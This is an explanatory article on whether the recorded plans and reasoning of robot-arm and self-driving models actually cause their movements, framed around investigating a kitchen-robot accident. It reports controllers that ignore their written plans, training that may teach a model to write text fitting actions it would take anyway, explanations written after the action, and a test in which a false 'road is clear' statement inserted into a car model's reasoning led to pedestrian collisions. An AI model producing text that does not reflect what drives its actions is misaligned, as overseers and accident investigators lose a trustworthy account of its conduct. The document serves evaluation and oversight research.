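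The internal states of the two VLA models encoded the new word. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the requested object from each network's internal state, and it was almost perfectly accurate. In all four models, changing the instruction also changed the intermediate predictions of the movement, but usually not enough to send the arm to the right object. Recording a network's internal state therefore may not settle the matter, because the recording could contain a clear trace of "milk" while the arm reached for the ketchup.

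The likely cause is the final stage of training, when developers adapt a general model to particular tasks. Before this stage, π0.5's internal representations of the instructions were grouped mainly by object, but afterwards those in the middle of the network were grouped mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues note that this pattern does not establish a cause, but it fits the formula well.

The test is deliberately severe, since the simulated training data paired each scene with one usual object. A home robot that has learned many tasks in many kitchens should do better. But it could acquire the same habit if the manufacturer then adapts it to one household where the mug goes into the sink first every morning. The habit would matter most when the planner responds to a hazard with an unusual command, such as "leave the mug and take the plate".

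### A plan the arm did not need

A controller can also ignore its plan because it gets the same information elsewhere. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, using a system adapted from π0.5. The system's planner outputs numbers instead of words, grouped into waypoints that each give a target arm position, the gripper state and the number of movement steps to take.

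The researchers erased the plan's targets by replacing each one with the arm's current position, so the plan was in effect to stay still. The robot still succeeded in 91.0% of attempts on a set of long simulated tasks, the same rate as before.

They also measured the effect on individual movements while keeping the random noise fixed. Erasing the target changed the movement 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. Swapping the main camera image changed it 281% as much, and swapping the user's instruction 158% as much. The controller was therefore using the camera image and the user's instruction, but made little use of the planner's targets.

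The same could happen with a subtask written in words. A kitchen robot's controller might receive both the subtask "pick up the mug" and the user's instruction, "clear the table". If it could infer from the instruction and the camera images that it should pick up the mug, the arm's movement would match the log, but removing the subtask from the controller's input might have made no difference.

Xie and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by feeding the target directly into every layer of the controller. Erasing the target then changed the movement more than three times as much as new noise did, but success with the plan intact fell to 15%. The controller relied on the planned displacement and made too little use of the cameras to correct its course. A kitchen robot like that might keep reaching for where the mug had been a second earlier. An investigator who found that the recorded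 plan strongly affected the movement should not assume that the controller was working well.

### What an investigator can conclude from a line of text

A correct subtask in the log does not show that the robot carried it out. "Grasp the screw" was the right command, but the arm kept picking up vegetables from the table. A manufacturer that provides a log of sensible commands has shown that the planner worked well, but an investigator would still need the video or the motor data to learn what the arm did.

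Success also does not show that the robot followed the command. Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with sentences assembled at random from words such as "cat" and "volcano". In scenes where each table had one usual object, π0.5 still completed the original task 64.9% of the time and FastWAM 87.0%. Where several tasks shared a scene, similar nonsense cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. A completed task is therefore better evidence that the robot followed its command when there were many other things it might plausibly have done.

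An investigator can roughly judge how much a match between text and movement shows by considering what the robot usually does. If it nearly always takes the mug first, then "pick up the mug" followed by a grasp of the mug is weak evidence that the words mattered, because a robot that ignored its commands would have done the same. If the recorded subtask was "pick up the plate" and the robot took the plate instead of the mug, the words probably did matter.

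An investigator could look for such examples in the robot's older records by finding mornings when the planner departed from the routine and checking whether the arm did too. The motor data might show where the arm went, but if the recorder had already overwritten the images, the investigator would find it hard to establish that a mug was on the table that day.

A clear mismatch is easier to interpret. If the log contains "pick up the plate" and the video shows the arm lifting the mug, the command did not determine which object the robot took. That points to the low-level stage, although whoever connected it to a planner with a different vocabulary may be partly at fault. Investigators need further tests to find the component that failed.

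In the case of the woman with the scalded arm, the recorded text matched the robot's movement. A match is less informative than a mismatch, so an investigator would need a substitution test, which replaces the recorded text with a different command. If the robot still reached for the mug when the text was "pick up the plate", the recorded command probably had little effect on which object it chose.

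### How far better methods narrow the gap

Developers can reply that these are problems of current training, and that they already know how to reduce them. The gains so far are substantial:

| Change | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards use of the instruction (Lian and colleagues) | Success on four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| The same training | Success in picking up and placing real vegetables | 59.2% | 80.8% |
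| A wider range of commands (Chen and colleagues) | Average progress on real tasks with several steps | 64% | 84% |
| A stronger but limited route for waypoints (Xie and colleagues) | Success on long simulated tasks | 91.0% | 96.2% |

LangForce, Lian and colleagues' method, trains a model to predict movements both with and without the instruction. It adds a reward when the model's internal features make the instruction easier to guess than the image alone would. The same demonstrations can then produce a robot that relies more on the instruction. The vegetable test is good evidence because the training data had four vegetables in the same scene, so the robot needed the instruction to pick the right one. But a success rate counts a dropped carrot and a wrongly chosen cucumber equally as failures, so part of the gain may have come from better grasping.

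Chen and colleagues expanded the labels on an existing set of demonstrations from about 38,000 task descriptions to nearly 2 million commands, including directions and positions in the image. Commands like these would also improve a log. "Pick up the mug" is ambiguous if there were two mugs, but an investigator can compare "pick up the object at" a given point with where the gripper closed.

Xie and colleagues got better results once they limited the influence of the waypoints and added noise to the targets during training, so that the controller also had to rely on its cameras. Erasing the targets then lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, where before it had no effect, which is direct evidence that the plan had begun to affect the robot's behavior. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60, a difference too small to prove much.

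Wu and colleagues added a check before each movement without changing the model. Their system generates ten possible sequences of movements, simulates the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the result fits the text plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills.

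The check also lets the text influence the movement, because a different plan could lead the checker to accept a different sequence. A recorder on such a robot should store the rejected sequences and the checker's verdicts, as they would help explain why the arm moved as it did.

All of these tests took place in simulation, where the system could predict outcomes by running copies of the simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of the kitchen, and its predictions would be less reliable. The checker also compares only two images, one from the start of the task and the predicted final one, so it could approve a movement that put the mug safely in the sink but passed through the space where the woman's arm was.

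Getting robots to follow instructions about how to do something is harder. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to write a correction for each failed attempt in simulation, such as advice on where to move the gripper. They reran each attempt with the correction, with its advice reversed, and with a new random seed but no advice.

For three general VLA models, correct advice rescued 12.8% of the failures and reversed advice rescued 11.8%. Trying again with a new seed rescued 28.2%, though this comparison is a little unfair because the runs with advice kept the seed that had already led to failure. That doesn't affect the comparison between correct and reversed advice, where the content of the advice made almost no difference. Park and colleagues also tested the LangForce model. Correct advice rescued 6.0% of its failures and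 reversed advice 1.2%, a difference too small to rule out chance, and trying again rescued 9.5%.

They suspected that the training data was again the cause. A demonstration usually has one sentence for its whole length, even though the arm reaches, grasps and lifts in that time. They therefore added more than 270,000 sentences, each describing the movement in one part of a demonstration. Models trained with these sentences moved the arm in the stated direction in about 84% of the episodes they compared, against about 53% for models trained without them. Chance would give 50%. Task success did not consistently improve.

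The benefit also did not extend to harder instructions. In one test, an invisible barrier stood on one side of a carrot, and the robot had instructions to approach from the other side. Some robots put the carrot on the plate, but all of these passed over the barrier on the way. These results come from short tasks with one type of simulated robot, so other robots may do better.

For a home robot, the instructions that prevent injuries are often of this kind. Suppose the planner had written "pick up the mug and keep it level". That line would look like evidence of care, and a manufacturer would want to show it to a court. With the models Park and colleagues tested, there would be little reason to think that "keep it level" affected how the robot moved its wrist.

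Manufacturers could help investigators judge whether a robot followed its recorded subtask by testing each version of its controller before release. In a fixed scene, they could change the object or the manner of movement in the command and count how often the arm's movement changes to match. If they stored the results with the version number, an investigator would know whether a command like "pick up the plate" usually sent the arm to the plate with that version, or did so only 6% of the time.

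## Does the recorded reasoning cause the action?

An investigator can compare a short subtask with a video of the arm, but most of a reasoning trace describes the scene or gives reasons for a choice. Suppose the kitchen robot had written "The mug is empty and can go in the sink" before it lifted the full mug. That sentence explains the burn only if the robot would have acted differently after writing "The mug is full". Researchers have tested for this kind of dependence in robot arms and self-driving cars, and the results vary a great deal.

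### A formal definition

Foutter and colleagues study driving models that write their reasoning in three steps. The first step, $z_1$, describes the scene, $z_2$ justifies a move, and $z_3$ names the move, such as "yield" or "turn right". A kitchen version might be "The mug is empty", "It can go in the sink" and "Pick up the mug". Their strict definition of faithfulness requires the following to hold for every step $k$ and every replacement text $z^*$:

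$$p\big(a \mid o,\ z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\ \mathrm{do}(z_k = z^*)\big) = \sum_{z_K} p(z_K \mid z_k = z^*)\ p(a \mid z_K)$$

On the left, $p$ is a probability, $a$ is the action, and the vertical bar means "given". The observation $o$ is mainly the camera images, and $z_1$ to $z_{k-1}$ are the steps before step $k$. The term "do" means that someone has replaced the model's step $k$ with $z^*$. On the right, $K$ is the number of steps, here three, so $z_K$ is the last step. The model writes the remaining steps from the replacement, and $p(z_K \mid z_k = z^*)$ is the probability that it ends with a particular last step. The other term, $p(a \mid z_K)$, is the probability of the action given only that last step. The sign $\sum$ adds up the products of these two probabilities for every last step the model might write.

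If someone overwrites the first step with "The mug is full", the model might continue with "Carrying it could spill the tea" and "Ask first", and the arm should then stay where it is. This definition is too strict for a robot arm because the images $o$ appear only on the left. The looser requirement compares $p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z), o)$ with $p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z'), o)$, where only the text differs. The action should change in the direction that the new words describe.

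A log of ordinary operation doesn't include tests in which someone overwrote the text to see whether the action changed. It might show that a car usually brakes after writing "slow down for the pedestrian", but the pedestrian in the images could have caused both the sentence and the braking.

Foutter and colleagues define consistency as a product of simple checks:

$$F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

$R(u,v)$ is 1 if two items $u$ and $v$ fit together and 0 if they do not. The five pairs are images and description, description and justification, justification and named move, named move and action, and justification and action. A single misfit makes the score $F$ zero. A faithful model provably always scores 1 if the judge of fit is perfect, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but it is not sufficient because a model that bypasses its text can also score 1.

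The proof assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before. A model that turned right whenever it wrote "turn left" would satisfy the equation, since the words would control the car, but it would fail the consistency check. An investigator therefore needs to know both that the words affected the movement and that the movement matched their meaning.

### What training for consistency achieves

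Before trying to improve consistency, Foutter and colleagues checked whether better driving went with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. Both had learned from demonstrations, and one had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared both planned paths with the path an expert driver took.

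The second version's path improved most reliably when its reasoning also improved, but it was often more accurate even when the reasoning was no different or worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right for 200 samples divided into small groups. The comparison also could not show whether the reasoning caused the steering, because nobody changed the text to see what the car would do.

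They trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to score the five pairs. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and matched the majority label of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. They then used reinforcement learning to train a driving model, rewarding both an accurate path and a good score from the critic. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of its outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded mainly for its path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

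This improves consistency, but the model can earn the reward in two ways. It can learn to act on what it writes, or it can learn to write text that suits the action it would have taken anyway. The critic cannot distinguish between the two. For example, a kitchen robot that lifts every mug it finds could learn to write "There is a mug on the table, so I will clear it". Each sentence would match the action, even though the words might have no effect on the arm.

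Such training could make an investigator's job harder. Without further tests, the best sign of unfaithful text in a log is a mismatch between the text and the robot's movement. If training removes the mismatches but leaves the bypass in place, investigators may find the log more convincing even though it is no more informative.

Foutter and colleagues also tested the model on 66 scenes into which Gemini had painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The new model's reasoning and path both responded properly, and for matching reasons, in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The test changed the images but not the words, so even a good result could mean that the images drove both the text and the path.

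### Cutting the reasoning short

An earlier method makes the robot act before it has finished writing. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, applied it to a simulated robot arm whose model writes a plan, a subtask, a movement and a list of visible objects before each action. Their measure of action faithfulness is:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

$A$ is the action the model produces after all its reasoning steps, and $A_i$ is the action it produces when forced to act after the first $i$ steps. The double bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers in the two actions, counting each difference as positive. If three numbers differ by 2, 0 and −1, the score is 3. A score of zero means that the reasoning after step $i$ did not change the action.

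The measure takes little compute, but it cannot distinguish the effect of what the later text means from the effect of having more text. The distance was notably small when Duan and colleagues forced the model to act before any reasoning, which they think is probably because the model began as one that acted without reasoning. The model could apparently get close to its final action with no reasoning, so the larger distances partway through may come partly from interrupting a text that the model had learned to finish.

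Duan and colleagues also built a version that updates its reasoning in the background while the arm keeps acting on older text. In simulation, this cut the time per action from about 5 seconds to 0.7 and raised the success rate from 70.3% to 77.5%. This version's faithfulness scores were generally lower, probably because the text lagged further behind the action. If a recorder on such a robot paired each action with the newest text, it would sometimes store reasoning that the robot had not used to produce that action.

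### Grasping with DeepThinkVLA

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected the reasoning while the model was writing it. Without changing the robot's own model, they trained a separate one to estimate whether an unfinished reasoning trace would turn out to be correct, and to steer the choice of words if it probably would not. They wanted to know whether they could correct the text and whether doing so would change the robot's behaviour as intended.

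One of the two models Karnik and colleagues tested was DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm and generates a new trace before every chunk of ten steps. 81.12% of its traces included an intent to grasp or release something. For each of these, they compared the gap between the gripper's fingers before the trace with the gap during the next chunk, and counted a change of more than 2 mm as motion.

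| Finger motion in the next chunk | With the model's own reasoning | With corrected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| None | 76.1% | 75.6% |

Much of the 76.1% probably reflects timing, so it is less damning than it looks. Picking something up and putting it down requires the fingers to close once and open once. If an attempt takes 150 steps, the model writes 15 traces, and about 12 of them will state an intent to grasp or release. Even a robot that always acted on its traces might move its fingers after only two or three of those, because the model can reasonably write "grasp the mug" while the arm is still approaching it. The measure also counts "no motion" if the fingers have already closed on the object.

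Motions opposite to the stated intent are harder to explain. When DeepThinkVLA's text described an intent to release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. Some of these traces may have described a later stage of the task than the robot had reached, since the model's text often describes the gripper as holding an object when it is empty. Closing the fingers would then be correct despite the text. Whatever the reason, the stated intent to release did not control the fingers in the cases where they closed.

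Replacing the text gets around most of the timing problem. Karnik and colleagues ran the same 100 attempts with eight versions of the reasoning:

| Reasoning given to the model | Attempts that succeeded | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | 0% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Objects misidentified | 87% | 25.8% |
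| Spatial claims changed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The success rates are too close to rank, but they don't rule out a true effect of up to about 10 points in either direction. The gripper commands did change, so the text had some influence. But if the robot acted on its reasoning, it should have failed badly when "grasp" became "release", and this edit disturbed the gripper less than gibberish did. On average, none of the versions changed the gripper's closest distance to its target by more than 1.3 mm. Some of the changed commands may not be direct responses to the words, because a slight early difference in the arm's position alters every image that follows.

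Correcting the reasoning did not raise the robot's success rate either. On a harder set of 1,509 attempts, correction raised the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

With corrected reasoning, the fingers moved about as often as without it, but their motion matched the text more often. The simplest explanation is that the corrected text better described movements the robot would mostly have made anyway. Installing such a corrector would make a manufacturer's logs more accurate, but it would give investigators no more reason to treat the logged reasoning as a cause of the robot's actions.

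### Braking with Alpamayo 1.5

Karnik and colleagues had better results with Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning was about the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers replaced the text with reasoning about the arrow, the planned path slowed the car to a stop. The error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

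They also corrected the reasoning during simulated driving and looked closely at 300 difficult clips. Braking statements rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed after such statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 m/s. More braking statements did bring more braking, but the speed total alone could mislead because it includes only slowing that follows a braking statement. If a car was already slowing while its text said "keep speed", correcting the text would add that slowing to the total without any change in the driving.

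Two other results do not depend on the text. The car's average excess speed over the reference drive fell from 2.57 to 2.27 m/s, and collisions in the difficult clips fell from 46 to 32. But Karnik and colleagues chose these clips because the uncorrected car had strayed far from the reference path, so some improvement on a second run would be likely even without correction. In the other 588 clips, collisions rose slightly, from 98 to 104, going by their percentages.

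A separate group also found, using a different method, that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its text, which strengthens the evidence. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences while the car drove along an empty simulated road. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 35 cm, and text about a car shortened it by 39 cm. Text about accelerating lengthened it by 8 cm. These small effects added up, and after 5.9 seconds of driving with the text about a car, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less.

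They then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted into the model's reasoning a false statement that the road was clear. Without this statement, the model had stopped for every obstacle. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

If Alpamayo wrote "the road is clear" and its car then hit someone at the kerb, the sentence would be a credible cause of the accident, but it would deserve much less weight if the car had hit a stopped car instead. Nguyen and colleagues warn that Alpamayo was trained on real roads and may have relied on its text more than usual because the simulator's images were unfamiliar. They therefore treat the sizes of the effects as upper limits.

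### Influence that has nothing to do with meaning

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same tests on ORION, a driving model that answers questions about the scene before it plans a path. ORION looks more trustworthy than Alpamayo 1.5 if judged by its logs. Its text agreed with its change of speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car, often because its text still called for braking after it had slowed to a crawl.

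The substitutions gave the opposite ranking. Of the texts that Nguyen and colleagues wrote for ORION, the only one that made it brake more than usual was an instruction to accelerate. They then took a trace that ORION had itself written before braking and inserted it throughout another drive:

| Text inserted | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine braking trace | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
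| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text influenced the car, but not through its meaning. Reinserting ORION's own text unchanged made no difference, so the method of insertion did not cause the effect. The meaning may have had no influence partly because ORION's planner receives a compressed internal summary of the words rather than the words themselves.

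ORION shows why a test that merely swaps one text for another can mislead. If "the mug is full" moves the kitchen robot's arm by 3 cm, an investigator might conclude that the robot responds to the danger of a spill. But it might have moved just as far after any change of wording. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, deal with this by subtracting the effect of a paraphrase:

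$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},\ a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\ a_{\text{own}})$$

$D$ is the distance between two planned paths. The model plans $a_{\text{own}}$ from its own text, $a_{\text{edited}}$ from text with a different meaning, and $a_{\text{paraphrase}}$ from text that keeps the meaning but changes the wording. If the edited text shifts the arm's planned path by 3 cm and the paraphrase shifts it by 2.5 cm, the change in meaning accounts for only the remaining 0.5 cm.

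In four driving models, including ORION and Alpamayo 1.5, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, this seems to conflict with the braking results, but almost any sentence will look unimportant compared with losing the cameras, and a shift of 35 cm can still matter to a pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues also used recordings of real driving, where the cameras probably give Alpamayo more information than they did in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator.

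### A wrong trace in a car park

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the carmaker Li Auto, reports the largest effect. The researchers trained a model to navigate underground car parks. It reads the signs, writes its reasoning and outputs a decision such as "turn right". The researchers then replaced its reasoning in every case with the same text, which described a right-turn exit sign and ended with a decision to turn right. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

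The researchers suspected that the model might be copying the direction from the inserted text. To check, they reversed only the direction words in each trace, changing "turn left" to "turn right", and left its scene description unchanged. The score was 16.80%, and they inferred that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and does not just match words.

The second test does not rule out copying. The reversed traces still contained the wrong decision just before the model had to give its answer, so copying that line would produce the same collapse. The experiment shows that the stated decision controlled the output, but not whether the sentence about the exit sign had any influence. To find out, someone would have to change the sign in the text and let the model write the decision itself.

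The effect was also much smaller when the model had to output a path instead of naming a turn. A wrong trace increased the average path error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Lin and colleagues measured the contribution of the reasoning as

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v, p_t, r) - \log p(d \mid v, p_t, \tilde r)$$

where $d$ is the correct decision, $v$ the images, $p_t$ the instruction, $r$ the reasoning and $\tilde r$ meaningless filler of the same length. The average was 1.81 for naming a turn and 0.09 for planning a path. With natural logarithms, the reasoning typically made the correct turn about six times as likely, but the correct path only about 9% more likely. A robot arm's action chunk is much more like a path than a one-word answer, so the collapse to 11.84% is a poor guide to what a wrong trace would do in a kitchen.

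### Explanations written after the action

Lin and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the model acts first and explains afterwards. With $z$ for the text, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the observation, the two designs are:

$$\text{Reason first:}\quad p(z \mid o)\ p(a \mid z, o)$$

$$\text{Act first:}\quad p(a \mid o)\ p(z \mid a, o)$$

In the second line, the action does not depend on the text. This design performed better. In the car park, acting first scored 74.50%, against 72.14% for reasoning first and 73.49% for a model with no reasoning. On 90 simulated tasks with a robot arm, the success rates were 69.2%, 67.1% and 62.0% respectively. The gain over reasoning first on the arm is modest, at about 19 of 900 attempts. Lin and colleagues think that learning to write explanations improves the model during training, even though the text comes too late to guide the action.

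Speed gives developers a stronger motive to switch to generating the action before the reasoning. The robot arm's model wrote an average of 172 word fragments of reasoning and needed only seven for the action, so generating the action first could deliver it about 26 times sooner.

An explanation written after an action cannot have caused it, and replacing the explanation would not alter the movement. The explanation's fit with the action is also weak evidence for an investigator, because the model already has the action in its input when it writes the explanation. If the kitchen robot lifted the mug and then wrote "The mug was empty, so I moved it", the sentence would be a rationalisation even if it were true.

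The text could still be useful as a lead. If the robot wrote "The mug is full" just after lifting it, the images probably showed enough to detect the tea, and an investigator could ask why the action did not reflect that. An explanation written after an action can also affect later actions if the robot keeps it in memory, so the sentence about the mug might help explain what the robot did next, though not the spill itself.

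A recorder therefore has to store the order in which the model produced the text and the action. The model's version number may not be enough to determine this, because Lin and colleagues trained one model on an equal mixture of both orders, and the prompt decided which it used. In the draft EBB standard, the field for a decision and its reason would look the same either way. Developers could also stop the model once it has produced the action and ask for an explanation only after an accident. An investigator should label such an explanation as later evidence, as they should a translation of a model's internal codes.

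### Why the findings differ

Even within one model, whether the reasoning affects the action can depend on the task. With DeepThinkVLA, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that supplying a correct trace restored 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a wrong instruction, in tasks where language alone set the goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the arm could still get its goal from the instruction when the reasoning was wrong. But if only the reasoning names which of six objects on a table is the right one, a wrong name could easily send the arm to the wrong place.

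Whether a recorded line affects the robot's action also depends on the kind of claim it makes. An object's name can decide where the arm goes, and a line such as "turn right" can decide a one-word answer. A line such as "the gripper is now holding the mug" may have less effect, because the robot may be able to tell this from its cameras whatever the text says. If an investigator finds that changing "mug" to "plate" redirects the arm, this shows that the robot uses object names. It doesn't show that "the mug is empty" had as much effect on how carefully the robot lifted the mug.

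Training may also strengthen the link between reasoning and action, though the evidence is inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1, an earlier model, than in Alpamayo 1.5, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning aimed at aligning text and action. But they also report that the newer model has a stronger base model and more training data. DeepThinkVLA had reinforcement learning for the same purpose, and its stated intentions still had little influence on its fingers.

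A developer who could make the text control the robot's movement might still choose not to. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a tight link between the two lets a false sentence cause a crash, as "the road is clear" did in their simulator. A loose link protects people from the model's mistakes in writing, but makes the text a poor explanation of what the model did. A manufacturer could reasonably choose a loose link for a robot that carries hot tea, but the robot's recorded reasoning would then be weaker evidence after an accident.

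## How can an investigator find which part of the robot failed?

An investigator can trace the accident from the instruction to the injury and compare each stage with the next. If two neighbouring stages are inconsistent, something probably went wrong between them, which narrows down the parts to test. Reading the recorded text alone isn't enough, because it may have had little effect on the robot's movement.

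| Comparison | Example of a mismatch | Likely fault | Evidence needed beyond the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with scene | "Clear the table" while someone is still drinking | Unclear instruction | Images of the table, the user's account |
| Scene with text | "The mug is empty" when it is full | Perception or planner | The images the model received, its memory and system prompt |
| Text with commanded motion | "Pick up the plate", but the action chunk takes the arm to the mug | Controller | The chunk before and after the safety filter, substitution tests |
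| Commanded with measured motion | A command to turn the wrist 12 degrees, and a turn of 31 | Hardware, or something pushing the arm | Motor positions and torques, an inspection of the wrist |
| Motion with harm | The arm moves as it should, but the mug's handle snaps off | Outside event | Video, the broken mug, witness accounts |

The woman's instruction to "clear the table" was reasonable after breakfast but unclear, because she still had tea in her mug and may have meant only the plates. The planner may still have been at fault. If it was able to ask questions, the investigator should find out why it didn't ask one.

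A mismatch between the scene and the text could mean that the robot never detected the tea, which is a perception fault, or that it detected the tea and planned to pick up the mug anyway. To check which happened, an investigator can add the sentence "The mug is full of hot tea" and rerun the planner on the recorded images. If the planner now writes "ask whether she has finished", it probably lacked the information before. If it still writes "pick up the mug", the fault is more likely in the planning.

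Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at Google DeepMind in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*. On simulated tasks with several steps, their robot succeeded 38.8% of the time when its planner had only camera images, and 52.4% when the planner also had a written description of the scene, including the simulator's data on which objects were touching. The planner was the same, so better information about the scene explains the gain.

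Software can make some of these comparisons, but not reliably. *Guardian* (2025) describes a vision-language model that checks a robot's plans and movements separately. It recognised 91% of successful movements but only 76% of failed ones, and it was right on only 63% of subtasks that named the wrong object. If a checker like this finds no failure, that is weak evidence that none occurred.

To compare the text with the commanded motion, an investigator has to calculate from the chunk's numbers where the gripper would have gone. Comparing the commanded motion with the measured motion is much simpler, so the investigator should do that before studying the model for weeks.

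The robot may still be at fault even when an outside event helped cause the injury. If the woman reached across the table just as the arm lifted the mug, her movement contributed to the burn, but a home robot should allow for people reaching across a breakfast table. The investigator should therefore enter the mismatches in a why-because graph, which can include several causes.

### When more than one comparison fails

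One error often causes others. A robot that stops too far from the table may grasp the mug badly and then drop it, so the log contains three errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, attribute a failure to the earliest error that the robot never recovered from and that kept it from finishing the task. If the robot never manages to grasp an object, the cause is the grasp, even if the log also contains a failed attempt to put the object down. If it picks the object up on a later try and then misplaces it, the cause is the placement.

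They applied this rule to 81 failures from 100 attempts at simulated household tasks. Planning accounted for 21.0% of the failures, moving and positioning the robot's base for 25.9%, and handling objects for 53.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the labels and people checked them. In a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all chose the same category for 26. This agreement is good, but the reviewers had the simulator's exact record of every object's position, which nobody would have for a real kitchen.

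The rule works less well when one part of a system exists to catch another part's mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a study of software agents, blame the checker if it misses an error it was responsible for catching. Suppose the planner wrote "The mug is empty", and a safety filter that should have limited the tilt of any mug let the movement through. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, an investigator would blame the planner's error, but under Chen and colleagues' rule, the filter. An investigator should report both, since fixing either might have prevented the burn.

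A log full of readable text can also lead investigators to blame the planner too much. In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) diagnosed failures of simulated robots in three stages. They applied fixed rules to the simulator's records, used a language model to judge the cases the rules left open, and had people settle those that were still uncertain. For the two systems that learned movements directly from demonstrations, the rules alone would have overstated perception and reasoning errors, because a misremembered item is easier to detect in the records than a motor fault is in video. After all three stages, physical execution errors were the largest group of failures in every system they diagnosed, at 37% to 55%.

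The kitchen log has the same bias, since an error in "The mug is empty" is easier to spot than a wrist turning slightly too fast. Software that diagnoses failures can also wrongly attribute them to language. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a robot that revises its commands after a failure. When the arm put a blue block near a green one instead of on top of it, the system might trace the failure to the wording and specify the exact centre of the green block in its next command, although the fault was in the arm's control.

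Other evidence also suggests examining the controller closely. *LADDER* (2026), a test of robots on long tasks, attributes only 7.1% of failures to the planning level in one type of system that verifies its steps, and 13.8% in another. The main problem was that the low-level stage failed to handle the intended object. But these studies count unfinished tasks, not injuries, and a controller that often drops spoons could account for most of these failures without hurting anyone. The figures are a good reason to check the controller, but they don't show that it caused a particular burn.

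### Testing one part at a time

A mismatch shows an investigator where to look, but not whether the accident would have happened without it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit for software agents. Robotics researchers deal with this by testing the planner and the controller separately, or by replacing one of them with a component known to work.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-OS*, scored the two parts separately on ten long tasks in simulation. They divided each task into subtasks and reset the simulator to the correct starting state for each one, so that an early mistake could not spoil the later scores. The two scores are

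$$\text{Planning} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(p_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Execution} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(a_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of subtasks, $I(p_t)$ is 1 if the plan for subtask $t$ is right and 0 if not, and $S(a_t)$ is 1 if the robot's actions complete the subtask and 0 if not. For the execution score, the researchers gave the controller the correct plan.

Gao and colleagues' hierarchical robot scored 0.81 for planning in words and 0.84 for execution, so the two parts look about equally weak. They conclude that execution is the harder part whatever form the plan takes, but these scores don't support that for plans in words.

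The scores also suggest that a wrong plan doesn't always lead to failure. If the robot needed both a correct plan and correct execution, it would complete about 68% of single subtasks (0.81 × 0.84) and about 46% of tasks with two subtasks. But it completed 63.5% of whole tasks with plans in words. Some of the gap may be because errors clustered in a few hard tasks. However, the controller also received the camera images and the instruction, and Gao and colleagues show an example in which it corrected for a faulty plan. An investigator who finds a wrong line in the log therefore still has to show that it contributed to the failure.

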